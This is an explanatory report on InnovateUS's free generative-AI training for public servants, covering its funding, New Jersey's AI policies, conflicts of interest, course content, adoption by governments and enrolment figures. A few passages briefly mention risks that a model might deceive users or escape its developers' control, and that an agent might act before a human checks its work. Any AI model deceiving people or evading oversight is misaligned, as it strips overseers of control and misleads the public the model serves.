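# InnovateUS, The GovLab and responsible AI training for public servants

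## Who runs InnovateUS and how it grew alongside New Jersey's AI policy

InnovateUS is a free training programme for people who work in government. It offers online courses that learners take alone, live workshops and coaching, in subjects including data analysis, service design and artificial intelligence. Its AI courses deal mainly with generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content in response to a written request, called a prompt. By its own count, InnovateUS had trained more than 250,000 public professionals across all subjects by October 2026 (*From Curiosity to Capability*, on the blog of its partner project Reboot Democracy).

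InnovateUS is based at a university but developed its AI teaching with the New Jersey state government. The state issued rules on its employees' use of generative AI in 2023, then gave them their own chatbot in 2024 and offered an InnovateUS course alongside it. Beth Simone Noveck, who founded InnovateUS and directs the university centre that houses it, held senior state posts throughout this period.

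### The organisations

Noveck is a professor at Northeastern University in Boston and was deputy chief technology officer for open government in the Obama White House from 2009 to 2011. In 2012 she and Stefaan Verhulst founded the Governance Lab, or The GovLab, a research group that looks for ways to bring technology and outside expertise into government. The GovLab began at New York University and is now based at Northeastern, where Noveck also directs the Burnes Center for Social Change.

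Descriptions of how InnovateUS relates to The Governance Lab and the Burnes Center differ. In a funding announcement, InnovateUS (2023) called itself a project of both. On its website, it credits "a team at The Governance Lab". Jess Silverman wrote in *InnovateUS partners with New Jersey to launch free online course*, an article for the same website, that the Burnes Center houses it. Noveck directs both, so the differences matter little in practice.

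It is slightly less clear who oversees the programme. InnovateUS describes its governing body as a coalition of public-sector learning and innovation leaders, while Silverman (2024), in *InnovateUS expands free, online AI training for public sector with Google.org support*, mentioned an advisory board of federal, state and local government partners. Governments that use the training therefore help to oversee it, but the team at The GovLab keeps sole control over writing and editing the courses.

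### The money

The Rockefeller Foundation gave InnovateUS a grant in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, through the National Center for Civic Innovation. The foundation wanted several states to work together on "shared challenges related to public digital infrastructure", and its description of the grant does not mention AI.

Google's funding came next, with a more ambitious goal. On 17 October 2023 InnovateUS announced $2 million from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, to train 50,000 state workers in more than 15 states over three years. That is $40 per worker, a budget that only recorded online courses could plausibly meet. Google.org also promised a pro bono team of Google employees to help design the learning platform. InnovateUS planned to hand out 2,000 Google Career Certificates, the company's job-training qualifications in fields such as cybersecurity and data analytics.

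A year later, *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce* (Karen Dahut, 2024) named InnovateUS and the Partnership for Public Service as recipients. InnovateUS received $5 million, according to Silverman, bringing its total from two Google.org grants to $7 million. It was to spend the new grant on AI programming and on students who build digital services with governments through a program called AI for Impact. The Partnership for Public Service received the other $10 million and used it to launch a Center for Federal AI.

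The most recent award involving InnovateUS is one of 62 National Leadership Grants for library projects announced on 2 September 2026 by the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the leading source of federal money for American libraries (IMLS, 2026). The grant went to the New Jersey State Library, according to IMLS's *New Jersey State Library*. InnovateUS is a partner in the project, along with the Montana State Library and the Hawai'i State Public Library System. The partners will teach members of the public, rather than public servants, about AI and try to draw them into local civic life.

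### New Jersey's 2023 policy

Governor Phil Murphy appointed Noveck as New Jersey's first chief innovation officer on 13 August 2018. On 10 October 2023, Murphy signed Executive Order 346, which set up an AI task force, told the state's Office of Information Technology to write policies on AI, and committed the state to training its workforce. The governor's office announced the policy on 17 November in *Governor Murphy Announces New Policy to Promote State Employees’ Responsible Use* (State of New Jersey, 2023).

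An introductory video by Noveck's Office of Innovation and InnovateUS came out with it. The video, just under nine minutes long, covered what generative AI can do, its risks, and the duties of state employees who use it. On the accompanying web page, *Using Generative AI in New Jersey State Government*, the office promised a full course with InnovateUS in early 2024. The state had thus chosen its training partner within six weeks of the order.

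The policy is a permissive five-page circular from New Jersey's Office of Information Technology and the state's homeland security and cybersecurity offices. Staff could use generative AI to draft memos, letters and job descriptions, put public information into plain language, translate, summarise long documents, write code to analyse data, and make images, audio and video. The circular encouraged them to experiment and supplied prompts to try, including one for a jingle reminding residents to enrol in the state's health insurance marketplace.

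Most of the prohibitions concerned data. Employees could not give an AI tool personal information about residents, colleagues or themselves, or any confidential material. They could not use AI to transcribe or summarise meetings on sensitive topics, or to write communications about those topics. A catch-all rule barred them from entering anything they would not share publicly. These rules were strict, but the circular suggested commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, and the state did not yet offer employees an alternative.

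The circular also required staff to check every output for false or outdated claims and for bias against vulnerable groups, label AI-generated content, and record the model, prompts and methods used to produce it. An agency director or assistant commissioner had to sign off before "production use", a term the circular did not define. Anyone planning to base a decision on an AI summary was told to read the whole document first. The circular also included a reminder that summaries and transcripts fall under the state's Open Public Records Act.

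The circular was drafted hastily in places. One item in a list of prohibitions reads "Do use automated transcription" in confidential meetings, the opposite of the rule given two pages earlier. The policy's scope is also unclear. Murphy's office presented it as guidance for all state employees, and the body of the circular addresses all of them, but the header limits it to technology staff and to business staff who support applications and websites.

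### The NJ AI Assistant and the course

The course arrived some months after the promised date. On 3 July 2024 the governor's office announced both the InnovateUS course and the NJ AI Assistant, a generative AI chatbot for state staff, in *Governor Murphy Unveils AI Tool For State Employees and Training Course* (State of New Jersey, 2024). The state runs the assistant on its own infrastructure, with added security, and does not let outside companies train their models on its data. The assistant was meant to give employees a safe place to try the uses that the course demonstrates. Government Technology, a trade publication, considered the programme unusual because it was for government employees, whereas Oklahoma had recently teamed up with Google to train residents at large.

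Dave Cole, who succeeded Noveck as chief innovation officer, later explained the reasoning to Cara Eckholm in *An interview with Dave Cole*. Cole argued that banning the technology rarely works because people already use it in their private lives. The office was developing a tool for its own team when it joined with InnovateUS on the training, and building on state infrastructure gave it the most control over security. Employees could then test prompts as they took the lessons. Cole said the assistant came out six to nine months after ChatGPT, which would be the middle of 2023. The state announced it about nineteen months after ChatGPT's release, so Cole may have been thinking of the earlier internal version.

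The state described the course as voluntary, but it was less so for employees who wanted to use the AI assistant. The New Jersey Office of Innovation told employees to begin the training before using the assistant, and the training showed them how to reach it.

The state said the course would teach uses of AI "in line with State policies", and its content clearly overlaps with the policy. Both cover plain-language rewriting, summaries and drafting new content, as well as privacy, security and the risk of bias. The governor's office did not mention the policy's more bureaucratic duties, such as getting a director's sign-off or keeping a record of prompts, probably because the course also had to suit other governments. The state said the partners had designed it specifically for its workers, but InnovateUS offered the same course to public servants everywhere. According to Government Technology's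 *First Course Served, N.J. Partners to Broaden AI Training*, its makers kept it neutral between AI products because governments have different rules and needs. A course for every government can teach people to check AI output, but it is poorly suited to explaining whose approval a New Jersey employee needs.

New Jersey tied its AI policy more closely to the course in a replacement circular, dated 12 December 2025 in *Enterprise Governance*, the state's index of technology policies. The state now tells all employees that they "should take" the course before they use generative AI in their official capacity. This wording is weaker than "must", and the circular's header still lists only technology and web-support staff. Other rules also changed, largely because the state now had approved tools it could refer employees to.

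| Subject | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No course to take yet | All employees should take "Responsible AI for Public Professionals" first |
| Sensitive personal data | Never enter it | Permitted in a state-approved tool, for legitimate business, if the agency's head of technology agrees; still forbidden in public tools |
| Clearance | A director or assistant commissioner signs off before production use | The state's chief technology officer, or a delegate, clears systems that answer residents directly or help decide their cases |
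| Disclosure | Label AI-generated content and give the model, prompts and methods | Show a prominent notice on the systems that need clearance |
| Sensitive meetings | No AI transcription or summaries | Approved tools only |

### Noveck's two positions

Noveck was chief innovation officer when the state issued the 2023 policy and the video. Murphy named her the state's first chief AI strategist in his January 2024 State of the State address. She held both titles for a short time, as Government Technology's *New Jersey Appoints Beth Noveck as First Chief AI Strategist* reported. By the end of that month, Cole had replaced her as chief innovation officer, according to StateScoop's *New Jersey names former White House adviser as innovation chief*. So when the course launched in July, Noveck was chief AI strategist and no longer ran the Office of Innovation.

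She still had the strategist's title in October 2024, when Silverman quoted her on the second Google.org grant, but it is unclear whether she has it now. Murphy left office in January 2026. Cole, who stayed on under Governor Mikie Sherrill, went through the state's AI work in the interview with Eckholm without mentioning Noveck, which is weak evidence that Noveck has left the role.

Having one person on both sides has considerable advantages. New Jersey showed its staff a video 38 days after the executive order, which few governments could do if they first had to find a supplier. InnovateUS could design its course with the people who would take it, and Noveck told Government Technology that more than 100 people from government, universities and business had contributed. Learners pay nothing. InnovateUS also publishes its website under a Creative Commons licence that lets others copy and adapt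 the material if they give credit and share it on the same terms, so a state that became unhappy with the programme could adapt the existing material instead of starting again.

Noveck had an interest in the choice of InnovateUS whether or not money changed hands. In 2023 the state's Office of Innovation, which she led, made the video in partnership with InnovateUS, which she had founded. InnovateUS had just committed to reaching 50,000 state workers with Google.org's money. A state that offers the free course to its whole workforce helps InnovateUS meet that target and gives it a useful example to show the next funder.

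Noveck did not hide her connection to InnovateUS. Government Technology reported it in January 2024, and when she discussed the course with the magazine that July, she spoke as director of the Burnes Center and The GovLab, not for the state. Two New Jersey press releases omitted the connection, so a reader of either would have taken her for a disinterested official. The first, from November 2023, quotes her on the need to train public workers and gives only her state title. Silverman reproduced the quotation on the InnovateUS website and added that Noveck directs the centre that houses InnovateUS. The second, from July 2024, quotes her as chief AI strategist, praising the tool and the training.

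Other people also have ties to both InnovateUS and the state government. InnovateUS lists about a hundred people as its faculty and team, including Cole and the state's chief technology officer, Chris Rein, who was one of the two officials who signed the 2023 policy. Noveck did not sign it, and the rules came from offices she did not run, which counts in the arrangement's favour. But Rein's place on the list means that InnovateUS is less separate from the state's policymaking than it looks.

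None of this shows that New Jersey chose badly or that anyone broke a rule. The most important questions are whether Noveck took part in the decision to use InnovateUS and on what terms the state made it. An agreement between the state and Northeastern, written ethics advice or a recusal would largely answer them. The two releases mention none of these and give no price, though press releases seldom include such details. The training is free to learners, but the state may still pay for it.

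### Google as funder and seller

Google's funding raises a similar question, because the company sells AI to the governments whose staff InnovateUS trains. The grants come from Google's philanthropy, but its commercial side helped announce them. Google Cloud issued the 2023 announcement, in which Dahut spoke as chief executive of Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments. Dahut wrote the 2024 announcement, which Google made at the division's summit in Washington.

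InnovateUS answers that its funders have no influence over what it teaches. Some facts support this claim. The first AI course demonstrated Anthropic's Claude as well as Google's Gemini, and did not recommend one over the other. New Jersey's purchases do not suggest that Google gained an advantage there either. Cole told Eckholm that the state had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service and to Anthropic's through Amazon's, and built the assistant on that basis.

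Favouritism between products may be the wrong thing to look for, though, because a company that sells AI to governments gains when more public servants are comfortable using AI, whichever product appears in the lesson. A funder can also affect the curriculum without changing any scripts, by paying for one subject and not another. Rockefeller's grant was for digital infrastructure in general, while Google.org's $5 million was largely for AI. InnovateUS could keep full control of each course and still teach more about AI, and less about everything else, than it would have with different funding.

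## What the AI courses teach

InnovateUS consulted more than 100 people working on AI in government, industry and universities before it finished its first full AI course. *InnovateUS releases results of listening series on federal and state AI training* (Dorgelo and Valenta, 2024) describes three meetings. Representatives of 11 state governments attended the first, in December 2023. Staff from 19 federal departments, agencies and offices met in January 2024, and experts from 16 companies, universities and civic technology groups met separately that month.

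Participants wanted one free or cheap course that all staff could take at their own pace. They asked for exercises with real AI tools, using public or made-up data so that nobody would practise on residents' records. They also wanted quizzes, completion records for employers and frequent updates. Some thought managers should be trained first because they buy the tools. One state training manager worried that untrained buyers "might be talked into something" of no use to them.

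InnovateUS followed much of this advice. Its general course is self-paced, with exercises and self-assessments, and there is a separate course for managers. The consultation probably did not determine the format, though, since the budget from Google.org already allowed for little live teaching.

### The main course

Responsible AI for Public Professionals now has two parts, which last 35 and 32 minutes according to InnovateUS's *AI Course Resources*. When InnovateUS launched the course, it had seven sections and took about two hours. A later listing, InnovateUS's *Using Generative AI at Work*, gave its length as an hour and 45 minutes, divided into 24 short videos. The videos come with captions, worksheets and self-assessments. Learners need no technical background, and everyone who finishes receives a certificate.

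Part 1, Using GenAI in Government, begins with what generative AI is and how governments already use it. The examples in InnovateUS's *Responsible AI for Public Professionals* include Boston's AI audio summaries and municipal chatbots in Heidelberg, Germany, and Prospect Park, New Jersey. Two modules then cover ten kinds of task, including drafting, proofreading, summarising, brainstorming, writing code and analysing data. Another is role-play, in which a chatbot might act as a sceptical resident so an official can rehearse a public meeting. Learners write and refine their own prompts.

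The reading list for Part 1 still includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Participants asked for updates, and this list would benefit from one.

Part 2, Understanding Risks and Building Resilience, covers privacy, bias, copyright, "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Responsible use means keeping private data out of tools that the employer has not cleared for it, checking facts before relying on them, and looking for unfair treatment of particular groups. The exact limits depend on the employer. When Georgia adopted the course, for instance, the Georgia Technology Authority (2025) promised guardrails that matched the state's own policy.

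### One task from start to finish

The course divides a prompt into five parts: instruction, role, context, format and example. Suppose a city housing office wants to rewrite a public notice about renewing rent assistance in plain language. The case and the wording below are invented, but they follow the InnovateUS scheme.

| Part | What the employee writes |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Rewrite the notice below in plain language. Keep every date, amount and condition, and add nothing. |
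| Role | You edit letters to residents for a city housing office. |
| Context | The readers are tenants who must renew their rent assistance. Many will read this on a phone, and some are still learning English. |
| Format | Use no more than 200 words. Put the deadline first and the steps in a numbered list. |
| Example | A paragraph from an earlier notice that tenants found easy to follow. |

The employee pastes in the notice and compares the result with the original line by line. A chatbot might change "within 30 days of this letter" to "by the end of the month", drop the right to appeal, or ask for a document that the office does not need. Any of these errors could cost a tenant money, and the text would still read smoothly. The employee should also check whether the new version assumes that every tenant has a bank account or internet access. If the tone is wrong or the answer is too general,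 changing the context or the example often helps more than asking again.

Rewriting a general notice doesn't require a tenant's name, address, income or case number, so none of these should go into the prompt. The office can add names and addresses afterwards with its ordinary mailing software.

Replying to one tenant's letter is harder, because the personal details are what make the reply useful. Princeton CITP's review *Make America AI Ready* found the same difficulty in a different short AI course, which told people not to share private information, then suggested giving a chatbot their medical symptoms and their address. The reviewers concluded that a blanket ban makes AI less useful and that people have to understand the particular risks. An employer can ease the problem by approving a secure tool for sensitive work, as New Jersey now does, but staff must still know which tool they are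 using.

According to Reboot Democracy, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had received no training in AI used ChatGPT to help write a report to the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the chatbot's text understated signs of danger to the child. An hour's training might well have stopped the worker from sharing the details, but it is harder to train people to catch the understatement, because that takes knowledge of the family as well as suspicion of the software.

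### Courses for managers, lawyers and other specialists

InnovateUS's *Responsible AI for Public Organizations* is for people who run AI projects. It too has two parts, lasting 47 and 68 minutes. Part 1 explains the main types of machine learning and how to find a problem that AI could help with, choose between projects and test one in a pilot before expanding it. Part 2 covers the quality of an agency's data, the staff it needs and the management of risk. For risk, it relies on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

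This course began as a sequel to the main one. Silverman announced it in *InnovateUS launches Responsible AI for Public Professionals* as "Scaling AI in Your Organization", a set of 21 videos for managers.

Government lawyers have a longer course, the National Association of Attorneys General's *Responsible AI for Public Sector Legal Professionals*. The first part has 20 videos totalling an hour and 45 minutes, and the second has 15 totalling an hour. The lessons follow American Bar Association guidance. They start with everyday uses and the duty of confidentiality, then cover writing an office's AI policy and keeping different sets of data apart. The videos alone do not earn the continuing education credit that many lawyers need, but an office can work with InnovateUS to add live sessions that do.

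Another specialist course, AI for Public Sector Procurement, lasts an hour and covers purchasing from market research to contract management. InnovateUS gives it the motto "AI on tap, not on top". The course draws on five jurisdictions that already use AI in purchasing, and learners finish with a plan for their own first use of it.

In September 2026, InnovateUS, The GovLab and the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation released *Designing Democratic Engagement with AI*, a twelve-lesson course on consulting the public that includes 42 examples from 20 countries, according to The GovLab. The lessons cover topics such as setting goals, recruiting participants, reviewing what they contribute and telling them what happened to it. Much of this would be good advice even for officials who don't use AI. The course presents AI mainly as a way to make engagement easier, for example by sorting thousands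 of comments.

Live workshops, most of them an hour long, cover subjects that change quickly or provoke argument. InnovateUS's *Workshop Series* lists sessions on cybersecurity, on involving workers in decisions about AI, and on when predictive AI fails. A series called "Elephants in the AI Room" covered job losses, accessibility and energy use. For December 2026, InnovateUS's *What aren't we talking about when we talk about AI* advertised three unrecorded discussions for public workers with differing views, including sceptics. These discussions suggest that the programme aims to do more than promote AI. Brian Baird, a psychologist and former member of Congress, leads them, and participants may use pseudonyms.

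### What "responsible" covers

In these courses, "responsible" mostly describes the conduct of employees and agencies. Noveck told the Georgia Technology Authority that she wanted public professionals to know "when and how to use, and not use, AI". For an agency, being responsible also means choosing a worthwhile project, using sound data and managing the risks.

The reading list for the second part of InnovateUS's *Responsible AI for Public Organizations* includes reports on false fraud charges against unemployed people in Michigan, an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women, and racial bias in an algorithm used to manage patients' health. Few of the cases on the list involve chatbots. Several concern systems that score or sort people, which can do great damage without generating any text. Someone who takes only the main course will learn much more about chatbots than about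 these scoring and sorting systems.

The courses cover the safety of the underlying models much less, including whether a model might deceive its users or escape its developers' control. These risks are separate from whether a clerk has checked a notice, and a clerk can do little about them, so leaving them out of a 67-minute course for general staff is reasonable. But an agency can't judge from a certificate in "responsible AI" whether the model it has bought is safe.

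Lee Rainie of Elon University and Gregory Porumbescu of Rutgers University defended the practical emphasis in their October 2026 post for Reboot Democracy. They began with "P(doom)", the estimated probability that advanced AI will kill everyone, and with the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, over fears of uncontrolled AI. They argued that debating a possible catastrophe distracts people from useful things governments could do now, such as helping residents find the right form even if they don't know which agency issues it. They preferred to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularized for the view that AI will spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity did.

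The GovLab made a similar argument in September. Its post "The Halitosis of Our Times" blamed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on a chain of poor human decisions rather than a rogue AI. The post urged people to treat AI as engineering and stop talking about it like mythology.

Rainie and Porumbescu are right that better search is not superintelligence and that residents would benefit from it. But that example doesn't show how dangerous the most capable systems are. People who fear a catastrophe are mostly worried about models that can plan and act with little supervision, and careful use of a chatbot in a housing office would not make those models safer. Tracing an accident to human error is not very reassuring either, since people will keep making errors with more powerful systems. Governments also regulate AI, so some public servants need to understand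 these risks even if most do not. The two concerns compete for attention, but a state can train its clerks and also take catastrophic risk seriously.

### AI agents

The gap matters more as governments start using AI agents, systems that can look things up, operate other software and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. None of the self-paced courses in InnovateUS's *At-your-own pace online courses* is about agents, which InnovateUS covers in live sessions instead. *Working with AI Agents in the Public Sector* (2026) set out four one-hour webinars between 16 November and 14 December on how agents differ from chatbots, where they help, and when a simpler tool would do. The last webinar is about reliability, human oversight and the safeguards agents require.

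That is a sensible programme, but it leaves the subject out of the course that InnovateUS recommends to beginners. The habits taught in the main course depend on a person reading the output before anything happens. With the rent notice, the employee has time to catch a wrong deadline, but an agent with access to the mailing system could send the notice to every tenant before anyone checks it. Safe use then depends on someone deciding beforehand what the agent can open, what it can change and when it must stop and ask. A short module on those decisions would be useful in Part 2.

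### Whether a short course is enough

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (2026), Stephen Hill set out more demanding training. Hill argued that jobseekers, employees of small organisations and local public workers need more than a weekend crash course, including practice in choosing suitable tasks, protecting data, testing outputs and explaining where human judgement is still necessary. Even a weekend course would be many times longer than InnovateUS's main course.

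The proposed pilot would train 1,000 people in one urban and one rural region of Colorado on real or realistic work. Each trainee would build a "bounded" agent, which has set limits on what it may do, and would leave with a record of skills that an independent assessor had tested. In Hill's example, a county employee's agent finds the relevant policy, drafts a notice to residents with its sources, flags missing facts and stops for approval. The employee must still test the agent on difficult cases and take responsibility for the result.

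The objection still applies to InnovateUS, although Hill was not writing about it and the plan is a proposal with no results yet. Some of the people InnovateUS consulted had raised the same objection. One industry expert called "fingers on keyboard" the difference between success and failure, and a former federal executive warned that training without continued support "gets left behind". Another participant said, on the other hand, that employees have few hours for professional development and must fit this course in with their compulsory ones. A 35-minute lesson is easier to finish than a long programme, and much easier to offer to a whole state.

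InnovateUS's best answer is the Prompting Lab, a series of live practice sessions. *The Prompting Lab* (2026) lists 15 sessions between January and June 2026, including seven office hours to which public servants could bring their own work. Officials from Maryland, Colorado and Miami-Dade County led some of the sessions. A series of six workshops, due to start in January 2027, is close to what Hill wants. Participants will pick a task from their own jobs, build an AI-supported way of doing it and test the results against their current practice, usually with two weeks between sessions to try things out.

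The other forms of support are narrower. The AI coach that The GovLab announced in June 2026 uses questions to help officials plan a specific project, but it covers only public engagement. InnovateUS also offers coaching, though its website lists it under the Google career certificates.

Workshops and coaching give practice to people who choose to attend, who are likely to be the more motivated ones, but they do not provide independent assessment. InnovateUS awards its certificates for completion, so an employer cannot tell from one whether the holder would notice a false deadline in a notice. InnovateUS could test this within the self-paced format by showing learners an AI-written notice with planted errors and withholding the certificate until they find them.

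## How governments adopt the training and how many people take it

Public servants can take InnovateUS courses even if their employer has no agreement with InnovateUS. The courses are free on its website, and The GovLab describes the course for people running AI projects as open to everyone interested in using AI in government. A government that partners with InnovateUS gets its own access to the same material, sometimes with the government's own rules added.

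### What a partnership involves

The simplest way for a government to adopt the training is through a web page. InnovateUS's *District of Columbia AI Learning Hub* lists the two parts of the main course, some other courses and upcoming workshops. Most of the text is standard, including a reference to "state workers", although the District is not a state. California's page, InnovateUS's *Free Innovation Training Program*, features courses on innovation skills and human-centred design, or planning services around the people who use them.

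Governments can also host the courses on their own systems. According to Ohio's announcement, which InnovateUS published, the state put the main InnovateUS course in its internal training system for all state employees and contractors. It added a module on its own AI policy, which is presumably why the course had eight parts there and seven elsewhere. Ohio also built two secure practice environments, one running Anthropic's Claude and the other OpenAI's models. In return for the course, the state agreed to send InnovateUS monthly participation figures and survey responses.

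InnovateUS has published few other expectations of its partners. Its guidance mentions several calls a year where partners can comment on courses and workshops, and suggests that certificates may count towards a state's learning requirements.

InnovateUS does not appear to charge for its training. A spokesperson for the District told Government Technology that the training was free for both the government and its workers, according to *Washington, D.C., Mandates AI Training for Staff, Contractors*. Governments still pay for their employees' time, and Ohio had to provide its practice environments.

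### Adding local rules

Ohio's extra module matters because the state's rules are stricter than the course's general advice. The Ohio Department of Administrative Services' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in State of Ohio Solutions* requires an agency director or delegate to approve any use of generative AI for work. Employees must tell their agency when they have used it to produce something, and may enter only data that counts as a public record. Someone who had taken only the common course could break all three rules without realizing it.

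The National League of Cities' *How to Train Municipal Staff for AI* recommends teaching staff which tools their employer has approved and what data they may share. Georgia offers the InnovateUS courses free and plans to add AI modules to the cybersecurity training that its staff must already complete, according to the Georgia Technology Authority's *Training*. Delaware's human resources department developed its training with InnovateUS and the state's technology and education departments, as CoastTV's *Delaware launches AI training for state employees* reported.

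The District has done less to adapt the course. Its hub offers the standard main course and lists no lesson on the District's own AI rules. Employees can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but the District limits access to other AI tools, and employees may have to learn these rules elsewhere.

### From New Jersey to other governments

Maryland was an early partner after New Jersey launched the course in July 2024. In September the Maryland Department of Information Technology (2024) announced free, optional online courses and workshops for state employees. Ohio and Pennsylvania followed in December, according to the announcements listed in InnovateUS's *Upskilling the Public Sector*. Pennsylvania also ran a ChatGPT pilot. Harrison MacRae, the state's director of emerging technologies, credited InnovateUS with helping it deploy courses quickly.

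By July 2025, more than 25 other state and local partners were using the training, according to the State of New Jersey's *New Jersey Named National Leader in AI Innovation in New Report* (2025). InnovateUS lists later partnerships with Massachusetts and Georgia in November 2025, Utah in December, Delaware in March 2026 and Alabama in April. The Massachusetts entry names only the state's technology office, so the partnership may not cover the whole state workforce.

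Cities and counties have joined too. Indianapolis and Marion County launched AI training with InnovateUS in February 2025, and Alexandria announced free training for all city employees in June 2026. The GovLab names 35 partners, including the Cherokee Nation, Maine's health department and an association of New Jersey municipalities. Partners range from whole states to single departments, so the number of partners is a poor measure of how many workers have access.

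New York State piloted the training with 1,200 employees from several agencies, who took the course and then practised with AI Pro, a secure chatbot that the state built on Google's Gemini. In April 2026 the state expanded the pilot into a programme for more than 100,000 employees, as Government Technology's *After Pilot, NYS Expands Staff AI Training to Over 100,000* reported. That figure is the number of employees eligible for the training, not the number who have taken it.

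### Whether staff have to take it

InnovateUS has sometimes made its partnerships sound more compulsory than they are. In its review of 2024, it wrote that California, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Montgomery County, Maryland, had announced partnerships to "mandate" its training. In its own announcement, Maryland only offered the training. New Jersey called its course voluntary at launch and now tells employees they "should" take it before using generative AI at work.

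Ohio requires training at agencies that use generative AI, according to the Ohio Department of Administrative Services' *Ohio's Blueprint for Empowering Statewide AI Innovation* (2025). New York offers the course to all state workers but requires responsible AI training at agencies that choose AI Pro, according to McGraw's *New York Expands AI Training for State Workforce* (2026). Because these requirements apply to agencies that adopt AI, they do little about an employee whose agency has no approved tool and who uses a public chatbot anyway, as the child protection worker in Victoria did.

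On 12 February 2026, Mayor Muriel Bowser announced that every District of Columbia government employee and contractor must take the training. They have 90 days to finish after the District notifies them. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's announcement, *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026), mentions no penalty for missing the deadline.

It is also unclear how much of the training they have to take. The announcement directs staff to "Using GenAI in Government", which is the title of Part 1, while Government Technology described the required training as the two-part series. If Part 1 is enough, an employee can comply in 35 minutes without taking the part on privacy, bias and false outputs. That would be odd for a requirement about responsible use, and the District could fix it by naming both parts.

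Bowser wanted every employee to know how to use AI responsibly and keep residents' trust. The District's chief technology officer, Stephen Miller, said that AI was becoming part of everyday work and that the training would help agencies apply the city's six AI values, which include accountability and privacy. A mayoral order set out those values two years earlier.

In September 2024, the DC Department of Human Resources proposed basic AI literacy courses for everyone in *Creating an AI-Ready Workforce*, but expected more specialised training to be expensive. It suggested reserving that training for employees with a manager's referral or a sufficiently high performance rating. A free introductory course means the District does not have to limit who receives basic training, though it does not replace the specialised training.

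The best argument for making the training mandatory is that voluntary training tends to attract people who are already interested, and careless users may never sign up. The District's ordinary office software includes Copilot Chat, so a rule covering only people with access to AI would probably apply to most of its office staff anyway. InnovateUS, which gains learners from every mandate, had complained in a post for Google's blog that public professionals in the United States "are not required to learn the latest digital skills".

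The main argument against requiring all employees to take the training is that one course will not suit everyone. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice to governments, describes a general AI class that leaves an analyst eager to experiment, a procurement officer unsure how it applies to her job and an IT specialist underwhelmed. A universal requirement also covers people who seldom use a computer at work. If 33,000 people each spend 35 minutes on Part 1, the District uses about 19,000 hours of paid staff time, or roughly 37,000 hours if they take both parts. People who resent a compulsory course can also let the videos play without learning much.

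Even so, the District's choice is reasonable for such a short course. It would be better if staff who already know the material could pass a test instead, and if those in riskier jobs had to do more training. Ohio plans something similar, with separate tracks for developers, leaders, general staff and others.

### What the 250,000 figure counts

InnovateUS's best-known figure comes from the October 2026 report by its Observatory of Public Sector AI, a research project that studies how learners understand and use AI. The report's subtitle refers to "Training 250,000 Public Servants on AI", but Rainie and Porumbescu's post introducing the report gave that figure for AI, human-centred design and data analysis together. Unless every learner studied AI, fewer than 250,000 were trained in it, and InnovateUS has not published a breakdown by subject with the figure.

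Earlier totals show rapid growth, but they do not all count the same thing. Two come from outside the main series of InnovateUS announcements. The GovLab's *Launching the Observatory of Public Sector AI* gave the number of people the project had data on, and the radio station WGNA reported a total when it covered New York's expansion.

| Date | Total | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
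| October 2024 | Over 40,000 | Learners "trained" in more than 100 agencies | Silverman |
| End of 2024 | Over 50,000 | Learners "reached" around the world in 2024 | InnovateUS |
| Probably early 2026 | Over 150,000 | Public servants covered by the Observatory's data | The GovLab |
| About April 2026 | Over 200,000 | Public employees trained in 50 states and 80 countries | WGNA |
| October 2026 | Over 250,000 | Public professionals trained in all three subjects | Reboot Democracy |

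"Trained" and "reached" could refer to people who enrolled, finished or turned up to a one-hour workshop. It is also unclear whether InnovateUS counts each person only once. Someone who takes both parts of the main course and attends two workshops could be counted as one learner or four. Workshops are a substantial part of the programme, and InnovateUS counted more than 10,000 live participants in 2024.

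Learners submitted 106,300 survey responses before courses and 67,002 after them between June 2024 and May 2026, according to *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026). The second number is a rough guide to how many courses people finished, but it is probably too low because the surveys were voluntary. Neither number shows how many individuals took part, since someone who took two courses may have answered twice.

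Blake also described the 250,000 as public employees across all 50 states and the District of Columbia. But the earlier total of 200,000 included learners in 80 countries, so the 250,000 probably includes people abroad as well as American public servants.

### Three governments' totals

Reboot Democracy reported 32,981 workers trained in the District of Columbia, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio. Together these make up about 36 per cent of InnovateUS's total of 250,000, so the total depends heavily on a few large partners.

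The published totals do not show what share of a government's workforce has taken the course, because they do not separate its own workers from other learners. Ohio is the clearest example. By about May 2025, more than 4,700 state employees and contractors had taken the course, according to the Ohio Department of Administrative Services, and about 1,300 more were partway through. One state agency had also given the course to county staff, and more than 5,700 of them had completed it. County staff therefore made up over half of those who had finished. If Ohio's total of 28,000 has the same mix, fewer than 13,000 of those learners work for the state, and dividing the full total by the number of state employees would give more than twice the real share.

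A fair calculation of the share of the District's workforce that has taken the training would have to include contractors as well as employees. It may also need to include the school system's staff, because people can sign in with school system accounts. A percentage based on the District's ordinary payroll could be too high because it would count these people as learners but not as part of the workforce.

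Indiana's figure of 29,000 is the hardest to interpret. Reboot Democracy presents it as a state-level figure, but The GovLab's list of partners includes Indianapolis and Marion County, not the state. The state may have joined without being listed, or the total may include local workers.

The figures suggest that requiring the training raises participation. The District reported more learners than the state of Ohio, although Ohio began its programme 14 months before the District announced its requirement. Some District employees may have trained before the announcement, and the two governments may count learners differently, but the 90-day deadline probably made a difference.

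Figures for access to AI tools, or use of them, can also be mistaken for training figures. New Jersey reported in July 2025 that 15,000 workers, over 20 per cent of its workforce, had used the NJ AI Assistant, but that figure does not show how many finished the course. San Francisco was giving Copilot Chat to nearly 30,000 employees, according to the National League of Cities, while its city administrator, Carmen Chu, credited InnovateUS with in-depth training for "hundreds".

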